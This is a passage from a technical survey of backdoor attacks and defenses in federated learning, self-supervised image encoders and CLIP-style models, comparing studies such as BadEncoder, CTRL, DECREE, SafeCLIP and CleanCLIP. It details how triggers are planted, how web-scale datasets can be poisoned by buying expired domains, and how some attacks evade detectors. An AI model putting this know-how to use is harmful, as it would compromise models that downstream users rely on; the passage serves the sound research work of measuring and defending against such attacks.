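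In BackFed's tests on CIFAR-10, which is split artificially, Multi-Krum found more than 80% of the malicious updates for every attack. On FEMNIST, which is split naturally by writer, it found 26.3% for the fixed patch, 2.1% for the edge-case attack and 0.2% for IBA. About a tenth of the clients in each round are malicious, so discarding updates at random would have found roughly 10%. Multi-Krum did much worse than that against the edge-case attack and IBA because the malicious updates were closer to the others than many honest ones were, as in the example with five clients.

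DeepSight, which checks each update for signs of backdoor training, showed the opposite pattern. Its recall for the fixed patch was 10.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on FEMNIST. A ranking of detectors based on CIFAR-10 alone would have been wrong for FEMNIST. Heterogeneity may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in image type, network and number of clients.

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the split in *FedBAP* using a parameter h, where 1.0 means IID data and smaller values mean more uneven data. As h fell from 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.5, attacks succeeded more often and accuracy fell for most of the defenses they tested against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. Their main comparison uses 0.9, which is close to the IID end of their scale. They call h a concentration parameter, but if it works like BackFed's alpha, a value of 1.0 would still produce clearly uneven shares, so it is hard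 to say how their conditions compare with an alpha of 0.5.

The two studies otherwise have similar setups, with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, ten clients per round, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives average success rates near the end of the attack, in percent, first from Dao and colleagues and then from Yan and colleagues. The FLAME defense discards updates outside the main cluster, then clips the rest and adds noise.

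| Rule | Fixed patch | A3FL |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 / 97.9 | 96.9 / 100.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 / 1.3 | 31.9 / 10.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 / 56.1 | 60.5 / 99.7 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 / 70.3 | 64.5 / 97.6 |
| FLAME | 84.2 / 93.4 | 99.6 / 100.0 |

Krum does best in both studies, but accuracy in the patch experiment was only 44.0% with Krum, compared with 85.8% with FedAvg, presumably because Krum learns from only one client per round. Multi-Krum and the robust learning rate look useful in one study and weak in the other. The fixed patch is much stronger in Yan and colleagues' experiments even without a defense, so those experiments were a harder test for every rule.

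Dao and colleagues also tested FLTrust, in which the server holds a small clean dataset and gives more weight to updates consistent with it. They consider it unrealistic to assume the server has such data, because federated learning is meant to keep data away from the server. The clean data also did not reliably help. Against FLTrust, the BadNets patch succeeded 88.6% of the time on ResNet-18 but only 8.7% on VGG-19.

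### A defense that clients carry out

FedBAP moves the defense from the server to the clients. Each client runs a trigger inversion search like Neural Cleanse's, and the server averages the locations the clients report. Each client then fills the averaged location with a disruptive pattern and trains the model to classify the altered images correctly, so the model learns to ignore whatever appears there. A scaling factor strengthens this training whenever the training's effect weakens.

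On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FedBAP reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% for the BadNets patch, 2.4% for A3FL, and 2.3% for LP, which poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. With FLIP, an earlier defense that also has clients reconstruct triggers, the rate was 4.4% for BadNets but 100% for A3FL.

Yan and colleagues tested which parts of FedBAP matter. Without the scaling factor, the patch attack succeeded 97.3% of the time, about the same as with no defense. With a random pattern instead of an optimized one, it succeeded only 2.3% of the time. These results suggest that the defense depends mostly on the scaling factor and very little on the choice of pattern, although Yan and colleagues call every part essential.

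FedBAP also raised clean accuracy, from 85.8% under FedAvg to 90.0%. This is unusual, since adversarial retraining lowered clean accuracy in *TrojanZoo*. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features. But a version without scaling or an optimized pattern reached 88.6% while doing nothing to stop the backdoor. Clients in FedBAP do extra training in each round, which alone may account for much of the gain.

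The defender must choose the scaling factor's step size, and the right choice depends on the attack, which a defender who cannot see the data would not know. In tests with larger shares of malicious clients, Yan and colleagues used a step size of 1 against BadNets, 1.5 against LP and 3 against A3FL. With 40% of clients malicious, the A3FL backdoor tended to return at step sizes below 3, while a step size of 4 noticeably reduced accuracy.

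## Self-supervised image encoders

Most of the attacks described so far depend on labels, which the attacker either falsifies or exploits. Self-supervised learning uses no labels. A company collects a large number of unlabeled photographs and uses them to train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector of features. Other people download the encoder and build small classifiers on top of it for their own tasks, known as downstream tasks. Someone who tampers with the encoder can affect all of these classifiers, but may not know what any of them will be used for.

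### Learning and testing without labels

Contrastive learning creates its own training signal. SimCLR, a popular version, takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colors. The encoder has to give similar vectors to two views of the same image and dissimilar vectors to views of different images. For two views i and j of the same image, the loss is:

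loss(i, j) = −log( exp(sim(i, j) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(i, k) / τ) )

The sum runs over every view k in the batch except i. The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch has two images, which give four views, and τ is 0.5. If all the similarities are 0.5, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the similarity of the matching pair to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1, the fraction becomes 6.05 / (6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22) = 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. BYOL and SimSiam, two other common methods, use only the matching pairs.

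The standard test of an encoder is the linear probe. The tester freezes the encoder, computes vectors for some labeled images, and trains a single linear layer to predict the labels from the vectors. A nearest-neighbor test requires no training and gives each test image the most common label among the labeled images with vectors most similar to its own. Both tests produce a classifier, so testers can measure attack success rate in the usual way.

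### How an unlabeled trigger acquires a target

An attacker who can't set labels can still choose which images carry the trigger. Data poisoning attacks on encoders usually add it to images of the target class, as clean-label attacks do, and rely on training to link the two. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, explain the link with a simplified model. They assume that the vector of a triggered image is a mixture of the image's own vector f(x) and the trigger's vector f(r):

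f(x with trigger) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

If neither the image nor the trigger changes between two views, the similarity of the views is:

(1 − α)² + α² + 2α(1 − α)c

c is the similarity between f(x) and f(r). With α at 0.5 and c at 0, the total is 0.5. Training pushes the total toward 1, which it can reach only if c rises to 1. The encoder therefore learns to give the trigger almost the same vector as the target class, and adding the trigger to a cat photo moves the photo's vector toward that class too.

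Li and colleagues prove that the average similarity between a triggered image and the target class is at least α − ε / (2(1 − α)), where α is the trigger's strength and ε measures how imperfectly the encoder matches two views. With ε at 0.1, the bound is 0.40 for α = 0.5, 0.55 for α = 0.78 and −0.05 for α = 0.95. They conclude that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. Their measurements support this conclusion, which the bound alone doesn't prove, since the similarity need not fall when its lower bound does. As they strengthened the trigger, the target class's share of a triggered image's 100 nearest neighbors rose from 0 to 100% and then dropped back to 0. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, whereas in a supervised classifier it rose to about 100% and stayed there.

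### Why cropping defeats a patch

The link between the trigger and the target class forms only if the trigger survives in both augmented views of an image. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that their patch attack failed when the trigger was visible in only one view.

If each view of a 32-by-32-pixel image is a random 16-by-16 crop, there are 289 possible crops. Of these, 144 contain all of a 5-by-5 trigger patch placed in the center, so both views contain it about 25% of the time. Only one crop contains all of a patch placed in a corner, so both views contain it about once in 83,500 pairs. Real crops vary in size, typically from 20% to 100% of the image, so the true odds are better, but a corner is still a bad place for a trigger. Li and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. With the patch fixed in the lower right corner, where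 it works well against supervised classifiers, the attack succeeded 10.5 to 11.2% of the time, which is about chance.

Triggers that cover the whole image survive cropping but may not survive the other alterations used in training. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack that succeeds 99.7% of the time with a white square as its trigger succeeds 10.2% of the time with WaNet's warp. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) attributes such failures to triggers that resemble the training alterations, which the encoder learns to ignore. Its own attack optimizes a trigger to be distinct from them. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) instead calculates how to lay out the poisoned images so that cropping helps the attack.

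### Poisoning the photographs

Saha and colleagues pretrained encoders on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Before pretraining, they pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random positions on half the images of one class, about 650 images or 0.5% of the total. After pretraining, they trained linear probes on clean labeled images from the same classes.

The attack's effect is reported as false positives, the number of test images wrongly assigned to the target class, rather than as a success rate. With Rottweiler as the target, adding the patch to every test image produced 458 false positives for the MoCo v2 encoder and 966 for the BYOL encoder. Untampered encoders produced 25 and 32. ImageNet-100 has 5,000 test images, 4,950 of them from other classes, so the success rates were about 9% and 20%. Older self-supervised methods that don't compare views, such as predicting how far an image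 has been rotated, resisted the attack, but their clean accuracy was only about 20%, compared with 50 to 62% for MoCo v2 and BYOL.

Li and colleagues designed CTRL to survive the alterations. It strengthens two frequencies in the image's color channels without changing the brightness. This produces a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so any crop contains part of it. Converting a view to grayscale should erase the pattern, but in their setup this happens to only a fifth of views, so both views of an image keep their color 64% of the time. The table compares a randomly placed patch with CTRL when the attacker poisons 1% of the images. Each cell gives the attack success rates in percent, with the patch first.

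| Pre-training and test data | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | Untampered encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2 / 85.3 | 46.2 / 61.9 | 53.1 / 74.9 | 10 to 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2 / 68.8 | 6.3 / 42.3 | 4.9 / 83.9 | About 1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10.2 / 20.4 | 7.6 / 37.9 | 5.5 / 39.2 | About 1.5 |

CTRL lowered clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Li and colleagues also report a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but this requires a trigger five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. The results in the table use a test-time trigger twice as strong as in the poisoned images. With equal strength, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 36% in one experiment and 67.3% in another that appears to have the same setup.

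A poison rate of 1% can be a large share of the target class. On CIFAR-10 it amounts to 500 images, a tenth of the class. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so if the poisoned images came from the training set, every example of the target class carried the trigger. On CIFAR-10, attack success with SimCLR was close to 50% at a poison rate of 0.5%. Li and colleagues equate this rate with 100 images, but 0.5% of 50,000 is 250. CTRL's success also varied with the network design, falling from 85.3% on ResNet-18 to 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2, so Li and colleagues' description of the attack as insensitive to the encoder model is hard to accept.

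### Editing the encoder

An attacker who controls training doesn't have to hope that the trigger survives. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start with a clean encoder and a reference image, such as a photo of a truck from the internet. They then fine-tune the encoder toward three goals:

- Images with the trigger get nearly the same vector as the reference image.
- The reference image keeps the vector that the clean encoder gave it.
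- Clean images also keep their old vectors.

Jia and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which contains similar objects. For each encoder, they attacked three downstream tasks, including classifying the traffic signs of GTSRB and the house-number digits of SVHN. The trigger was a 10-by-10 white square, which covers about a tenth of a 32-by-32 image. The attacker trains on their own collection of unlabeled images, 50,000 by default, so no poison rate applies.

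| Pre-training set | Downstream task | Target class | Success, clean encoder | Success, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Priority sign | 2.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Digit one | 37.5 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Truck | 10.4 | 99.7 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | Priority sign | 1.7 | 95.0 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | Digit one | 46.1 | 97.6 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | Airplane | 12.3 | 98.5 |

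The clean-encoder figures for SVHN are high because "one" is its most common digit. BadEncoder still adds more than 50 points there, but a weaker attack could score fairly well without having any effect. A single encoder could also carry three triggers for three tasks, with success rates of 93.4% to 100%. The attack worked just as well on an ImageNet encoder released by Google.

### One encoder, many tasks

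These success rates apply to an encoder combined with a particular classifier. Suppose an attacker edits an encoder so that every triggered image gets nearly the same vector as a photo of a truck. One customer uses it with a classifier that sorts everyday objects into ten classes, including trucks. Of 9,000 triggered test images from the other nine classes, the classifier labels 8,910 as trucks, so the attack success rate is 99%.

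Another customer uses the same encoder to read digits. This task has no class for trucks, so a tester has to pick a target, say "one". The encoder still maps triggered images to nearly the same vector, so the classifier gives almost all of them the same label, perhaps "seven". The success rate is close to 0% if the target is "one" and close to 100% if it is "seven". The average over all ten possible targets is 10%, the same as chance. But the classifier is useless on triggered images, and an attacker who tries the trigger once will learn which digit it produces.

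Averaging the two tasks would give 54.5%, which describes neither customer's situation. Testers should report each task separately and say whether it contains the target class. When it doesn't, they can report the accuracy on triggered images and the share assigned to the most common class. Li and colleagues did something similar for CTRL, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the target class was missing, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to related classes, such as "bus" or "train" for a truck.

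The attack can fail even when the task includes the right class, because the classifier must also classify the attacker's reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photos separately on STL-10, and the success rates were 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The classifier had misclassified the last two. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.2%, so a careful attacker can avoid the problem. The results in the table above use one reference image per task and depend on the classifier labeling it correctly. The average over the three single photos, 37.2%, would be a better estimate for an attacker who picks one without checking.

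Within a task, a fair test would therefore average over several reference images, target classes, triggers and training runs of the classifier, and report the spread, since individual success rates can be close to 0% or 100%. It would also report the same trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, the number of labeled examples, and whether the customer retrains the encoder. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, retraining the whole network instead of only the classifier reduced CTRL's success rate from 86.3% to 71.7%. More labeled examples made the attack stronger and more consistent.

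### Defenses that expect classes

Activation clustering needs class labels, so Li and colleagues supplied them, but it still failed to identify CTRL's target class. They also tested SCAn, which looks for statistical anomalies in the feature vectors. While wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean inputs, SCAn caught 97% of triggered inputs for a patch attack on a supervised classifier, 63% for a supervised attack with CTRL's trigger, and 28% for CTRL itself. The less visible trigger therefore accounts for 34 percentage points of the decline, and self-supervised training for another 35.

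The likely reason is that contrastive training places triggered images among those of the target class. When Li and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on data poisoned with the same trigger, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, although the classifier gave them the target label. In the self-supervised encoder, the triggered images were thoroughly mixed with those of the target class, contrary to the assumption of latent separability. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) also concludes that supervised and contrastive attacks work by different mechanisms.

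Neural Cleanse also needs classes. A defender can apply it to a downstream classifier, but Feng and colleagues show that this works only if the classifier's task includes the attacker's target class. They backdoored an encoder with the digit "one" as its target. Neural Cleanse gave the digit classifier an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the detection threshold of 2, but gave only 1.23 for the STL-10 classifier and 1.49 for the GTSRB classifier. Jia and colleagues had reported 1.34 for a digit classifier in almost the same setup, so detection is unreliable even when the target is present.

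Saha and colleagues propose a defense that needs clean images but no labels. The defender trains a new encoder to reproduce the similarities that the suspect encoder computes between clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the new encoder isn't trained to respond to it.

### DECREE: finding a trigger without a target

A backdoored encoder gives unrelated images nearly the same vector when they carry the trigger. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the average similarity between random CIFAR-10 images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. On a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

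DECREE, a detector for backdoored encoders, searches for the smallest patch that makes the encoder produce similar outputs for a batch of images, with an average similarity of at least 0.99. It needs no labels or target class. It then divides the size of the patch by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a typical backdoored encoder, the result was 0.037, although the real trigger covered 9.8% of the image.

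Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 of them clean. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones, without access to the pre-training data. In a timing test on CIFAR-10, it took about 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. But all 333 backdoored encoders came from BadEncoder's recipe or from an attack on image-text models. Feng and colleagues kept only those with a strong backdoor, which for BadEncoder's recipe meant a success rate of at least 99%.

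DECREE failed to detect either of the two data poisoning attacks described above, which scored about 0.23. Feng and colleagues explain that it missed Saha and colleagues' attack because that attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in their test, and missed CTRL because its trigger isn't a patch. They also built an attack that keeps the triggered vectors apart from one another. It evaded DECREE with a score of 0.14, but its success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. They treat this as a serious drawback, though 69.9% is higher than many of the data poisoning results above.

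### PatchSearch and DEFUSE: finding poisoned images

PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), filters the training set before the encoder is retrained. It clusters the images, using the clusters in place of labels, then finds and removes images containing a small patch that pulls other images into the same cluster when pasted onto them. For one target class, this reduced false positives on triggered test images from 573 to 17, compared with 9 for an untampered encoder. The method assumes a visible patch, so it cannot isolate a trigger like CTRL's.

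*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an image matches its vector. It trains an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the suspect encoder's vectors. A clean photo of a dog should produce a picture of a different dog, while a triggered photo should produce the attacker's target or nonsense. A second, trusted encoder compares the original with the reconstruction, and DEFUSE flags the input if they differ too much.

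In the main test on seven attacks, DEFUSE found between 75.5% and 98.0% of the triggered images, with precision between 77.0% and 92.3%. Precision depends on how common triggered images are. Random guessing would give a precision of about 50% in this test, which implies equal numbers of clean and triggered images. With that balance, the 85.2% recall and 81.0% precision for Saha and colleagues' attack mean that DEFUSE wrongly flags about 20% of clean images. At the same rates, if only 100 of 10,000 images carried the trigger, DEFUSE would catch about 85 of them and wrongly flag about 1,980 clean images.

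In a harder test, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and let each defense discard up to 10%. The table gives the share of poisoned images found and the attack success rate afterwards, both in percent. The extra classifier is a network trained with 10,000 clean images to recognize poisoned ones.

| Defense | Saha and colleagues' attack: found | Success | BadEncoder: found | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
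| None | – | 51.2 | – | 84.1 |
| PatchSearch | 23.1 | 58.1 | 27.9 | 91.0 |
| PatchSearch with extra classifier | 98.3 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| DEFUSE | 43.8 | 49.1 | 39.4 | 87.9 |
| DEFUSE with extra classifier | 99.8 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Without the extra classifier, DEFUSE removed nearly half the poison from the first attack but barely weakened the attack. Both defenses needed the classifier to work well, and with it PatchSearch did almost as well as DEFUSE. DEFUSE had a clearer advantage on image-text encoders, where PatchSearch missed most of the poison even with the classifier. The BadEncoder columns are puzzling, because someone who downloads a finished encoder has no poisoned training set to filter.

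Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who adds faint noise to each triggered image to make its reconstruction more convincing. The chance that DEFUSE ranks a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one fell to 78%, then rose to 90% when the defender added random noise too.

### No common benchmark

There appears to be no standardized suite for self-supervised encoders comparable to *BackdoorBench*. Most of these projects publish their own code, and *DEFUSE* comes closest to a common comparison. But even its tests use a ResNet-18 encoder for some attacks and image-text encoders for others, including CTRL. The main protocols differ in most of the settings that affect success:

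| | Saha and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, image-only encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 or STL-10 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 |
| What the attacker alters | About 650 images (0.5%) | The encoder's weights | 1% of images | 650 images or the weights |
| Default trigger | 50-by-50 patch, random position | 10-by-10 white square in a corner | Color pattern across the image | 50-by-50 patch |
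| Downstream task | Same classes as pre-training | Other datasets | Mostly the same dataset | Same classes as pre-training |
| Classifier | Linear | Two hidden layers | One hidden layer | Linear |
| Labeled data | 1% or 10% of the training set | The task's full training set | 50 images per class | Not specified |
| Main measure | False positives | Attack success rate | Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs detected |

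The measured success of Saha and colleagues' attack depends heavily on the experimental setup. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 5.5% and Chen and colleagues 51.2%, although Chen and colleagues poisoned only about half as many images. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, while Chen and colleagues used 224 by 224. The two groups also used different target classes and classifiers, and possibly patches of different relative size.

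Defenses are also hard to compare. DECREE detected every BadEncoder-style attack on image-only encoders in its original evaluation, but detected 0.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images in Chen and colleagues' test. These figures measure different things because Chen and colleagues used DECREE to check individual images for triggers, although it was designed to check whole encoders for backdoors.

Li and colleagues' measure of clean accuracy also has a problem, because they draw 50 training images per class from the test set and then evaluate the classifier on the full test set. ImageNet-100 has only 50 test images per class, so on that dataset the classifier trains on the entire test set.

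## CLIP-style models trained on web data

An encoder trained only on images learns no words, so it needs labels before it can classify anything. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from web pages, far more than people could check. An attacker can use a caption as a label, and so regain much of the control lost when a model trains on images alone.

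### Captions in place of labels

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. It uses SimCLR's loss with the caption in place of the second view, which trains each image's vector to be more similar to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimizes the average of the two terms. Photos of dogs therefore end up near captions about dogs.

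This allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labeled training images. The tester writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. For example, if a photo has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog caption, 0.22 to the cat caption and 0.12 to the banana caption, the model classifies it as a dog.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with "banana" as the target by adding the trigger to assorted photos and giving them captions about bananas. These photos have little in common except the trigger, so training can reduce the loss by moving the embedding of any image with the trigger toward the embeddings of the banana captions. Afterwards, a dog photo with the trigger might score 0.40 for "banana" and 0.15 for "dog".

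The loss would also fall if the text encoder moved the captions toward the images, which wouldn't help this attacker. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) therefore uses many different captions containing the target word. It is then easier for training to change how the image encoder represents one pattern than how the text encoder represents every caption.

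### One chosen image, or any image with a trigger

Carlini and Terzis tested two attacks that need very different amounts of poison. The first isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The attacker chooses one image in advance and adds copies of it with false captions to the training data, to make the model misclassify only that image. With three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million (0.0001%), the model gave the chosen image the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, the same share, the rate was 20%.

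The backdoor has to work on any image that carries the trigger, a 16×16-pixel patch on a 224×224 image. Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs (0.01%) gave an attack success rate of 50% in zero-shot classification. The backdoor took a hundred times as many poisoned pairs as the attack on a single image.

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) needed fewer poisoned pairs than Carlini and Terzis on the same dataset, Conceptual Captions. Its patch backdoor succeeded 95.3% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs (0.0025% of the dataset), 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500. The captions are a likely reason for the difference. *CleanCLIP* used phrases like "a photo of a banana", which closely match the captions in the zero-shot test. Carlini and Terzis used only captions already in the dataset for their backdoor, to avoid assuming that the attacker knows the test's wording.

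A third experiment supports this explanation. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) also used template captions, but kept Carlini and Terzis's batch size and number of training rounds. Its patch succeeded 100% of the time at a 0.01% poison rate.

Carlini and Terzis also found that a 4-by-4 patch had an effect but a 2-by-2 patch did not. With 75 poisoned images, the model learned the patch only if it stayed in one corner. With more than 300, random positions worked better than a fixed one. Larger networks were easier to attack. The attack never worked on a network with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and always worked with 30 million.

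### Small shares of large datasets

These poison rates are far below the 1 to 10% usual for image classifiers, but the absolute numbers of poisoned examples are much closer. The table compares only patch backdoors.

| Model and study | Training examples | Poisoned | Poison rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, Pang and colleagues | 50,000 | About 500 | 1% | 94.5% |
| CLIP, Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
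| CLIP, Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 95.3% |

The attacks on CLIP poisoned a 100 to 400 times smaller share of the training data than the attack on the classifier, mostly because CLIP's training set is larger. The number of poisoned examples was only about two to seven times smaller.

The strength of a backdoor seems to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, as long as there are enough of them. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 and increased the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The share of poisoned images fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor was just as strong up to a million pairs and weaker at two and three million, so the number required may rise slowly with the size of the dataset.

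Bansal and colleagues also tested 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs. The attack success rate was at least 98.9% at every size, which is too close to the maximum to show much about the amount of poisoned data the attack needs.

Experiments that kept the share of poisoned data constant provide complementary evidence. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) used a patch to poison 0.05% of each of four datasets. The attack succeeded every time on the datasets with 1 million and 3 million pairs, where 0.05% means 500 and 1,500 images. It succeeded 31.0% of the time on MSCOCO and 1.3% on Visual Genome, which are both built on roughly 100,000 photographs, so the number of poisoned images was probably far lower. The datasets also differ in content, but the results are what one would expect if the number of poisoned images matters.

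If 300 poisoned images were still enough among 400 million pairs, the poison rate would be 0.000075%, but this is an extrapolation. In the closest experiment, Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's finished CLIP and trained it further on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. The backdoor succeeded 94.6% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. Because the attacker ran the training, this is a realistic threat to people who download models from strangers. It doesn't show what a few hundred poisoned images would do to a model trained on 400 million pairs from the start.

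### Buying a place in the dataset

Large image-text datasets are usually lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different image at an address the dataset still lists. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cost of doing this.

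The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can look for addresses whose captions already mention bananas and serve photos of other things with the trigger on them. This produces the same mismatched pairs as a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the label instead of the image.

At July 2023 prices, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied for less than $60 a year. Some later papers give a different figure for this cost (Huang and colleagues cite $10). In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs, 0.01% is some 40,000 images, and an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% for $1,000. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

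These quantities far exceed the 75 to 300 poisoned images in the backdoor experiments. Not all of the images would be useful, though, because the cheapest domains may host few with suitable captions. To check this, Carlini and colleagues found captions for ten ImageNet classes on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image as intended 60% of the time. This shows that an attacker can do harm without writing captions, but it doesn't test a backdoor at that scale because the experiment used the one-image attack.

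People still download images from these URL lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found only one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements, and no sign of a real attack. The search covered data only up to August 2022.

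The simplest defense is to publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of every image, so that users can reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now have such checks. However, the checks also reject images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Within about five months of LAION-400M's release, Carlini and colleagues counted 175 million modified images in it. Requiring an exact match would reject at least those images, which make up more than 40% of the dataset.

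### Defenses during training

RoCLIP, introduced by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, breaks the link between a poisoned image and its caption. It keeps a large, changing pool of captions from the dataset. Every few epochs (passes through the data), it matches each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. A normal photo of a deer gets another caption about deer, so the swap does little harm. A photo of a deer with a false caption about trucks probably gets a deer caption too, so the model doesn't learn the false association. Yang et al. report that the backdoor's success rate fell to 0% and the one-image attack's fell from 93.75% to 12.5%.

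The same three researchers later developed SafeCLIP because RoCLIP can lower accuracy and because poisoned pairs take effect quickly. At a 0.01% poison rate, they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones after a single epoch of normal training. SafeCLIP therefore sorts the data first:

1. It trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone for five epochs. A triggered dog photo ends up near other dogs, and its banana caption near other banana captions.
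2. It trains on all the pairs once, with a very low learning rate, so that the two encoders begin to agree without learning the trigger.
3. It puts the pairs whose image and caption are most similar into a safe set. Only these train with the normal CLIP loss. The rest continue to train as separate images and captions.
4. It enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data after each epoch.

On a dataset of a million pairs, SafeCLIP's first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its poison rate was 0.000375%, compared with 0.05% overall. In tests on 3 million pairs, no backdoor succeeded against SafeCLIP more than 0.3% of the time. RoCLIP also stopped the attacks on this dataset, but its average zero-shot accuracy over ten tasks was 9.7 points below that of an undefended model, while SafeCLIP's was 0.9 points above. Part of RoCLIP's drop in accuracy may be due to shorter training, since it was trained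 for 24 epochs, as its designers recommend, and the other models were trained for 48.

### CleanCLIP and fine-tuning afterwards

Filtering the training data can't repair a model that already has a backdoor. CleanCLIP fine-tunes such a model on clean image-caption pairs, combining the normal CLIP loss with losses that compare each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The image comparison encourages the image encoder to attend to the whole picture again, because it doesn't involve the caption.

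Bansal and colleagues tested this on models whose training data included 1,500 poisoned pairs, using 100,000 clean pairs. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and clean accuracy for the model with the patch backdoor.

| Fine-tuning | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 19.1 |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 18.5 |
| Separate image and text losses only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
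| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 18.1 |

The second row shows that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened the backdoors, although a little clean data often removes a BadNets patch from a classifier. CleanCLIP also had more trouble with the patch than with Blended, whereas most defenses in *BackdoorBench* did well against BadNets and poorly against Blended. With 10,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP reduced Blended's success rate to 5.9% but left the patch's at 53.0%. With 50,000 pairs, the patch still succeeded half the time.

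The choice of clean data also matters. When Bansal and colleagues took their 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO instead, the patch still succeeded 29.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% when they used SBU Captions. Clean accuracy fell by about four points with either dataset.

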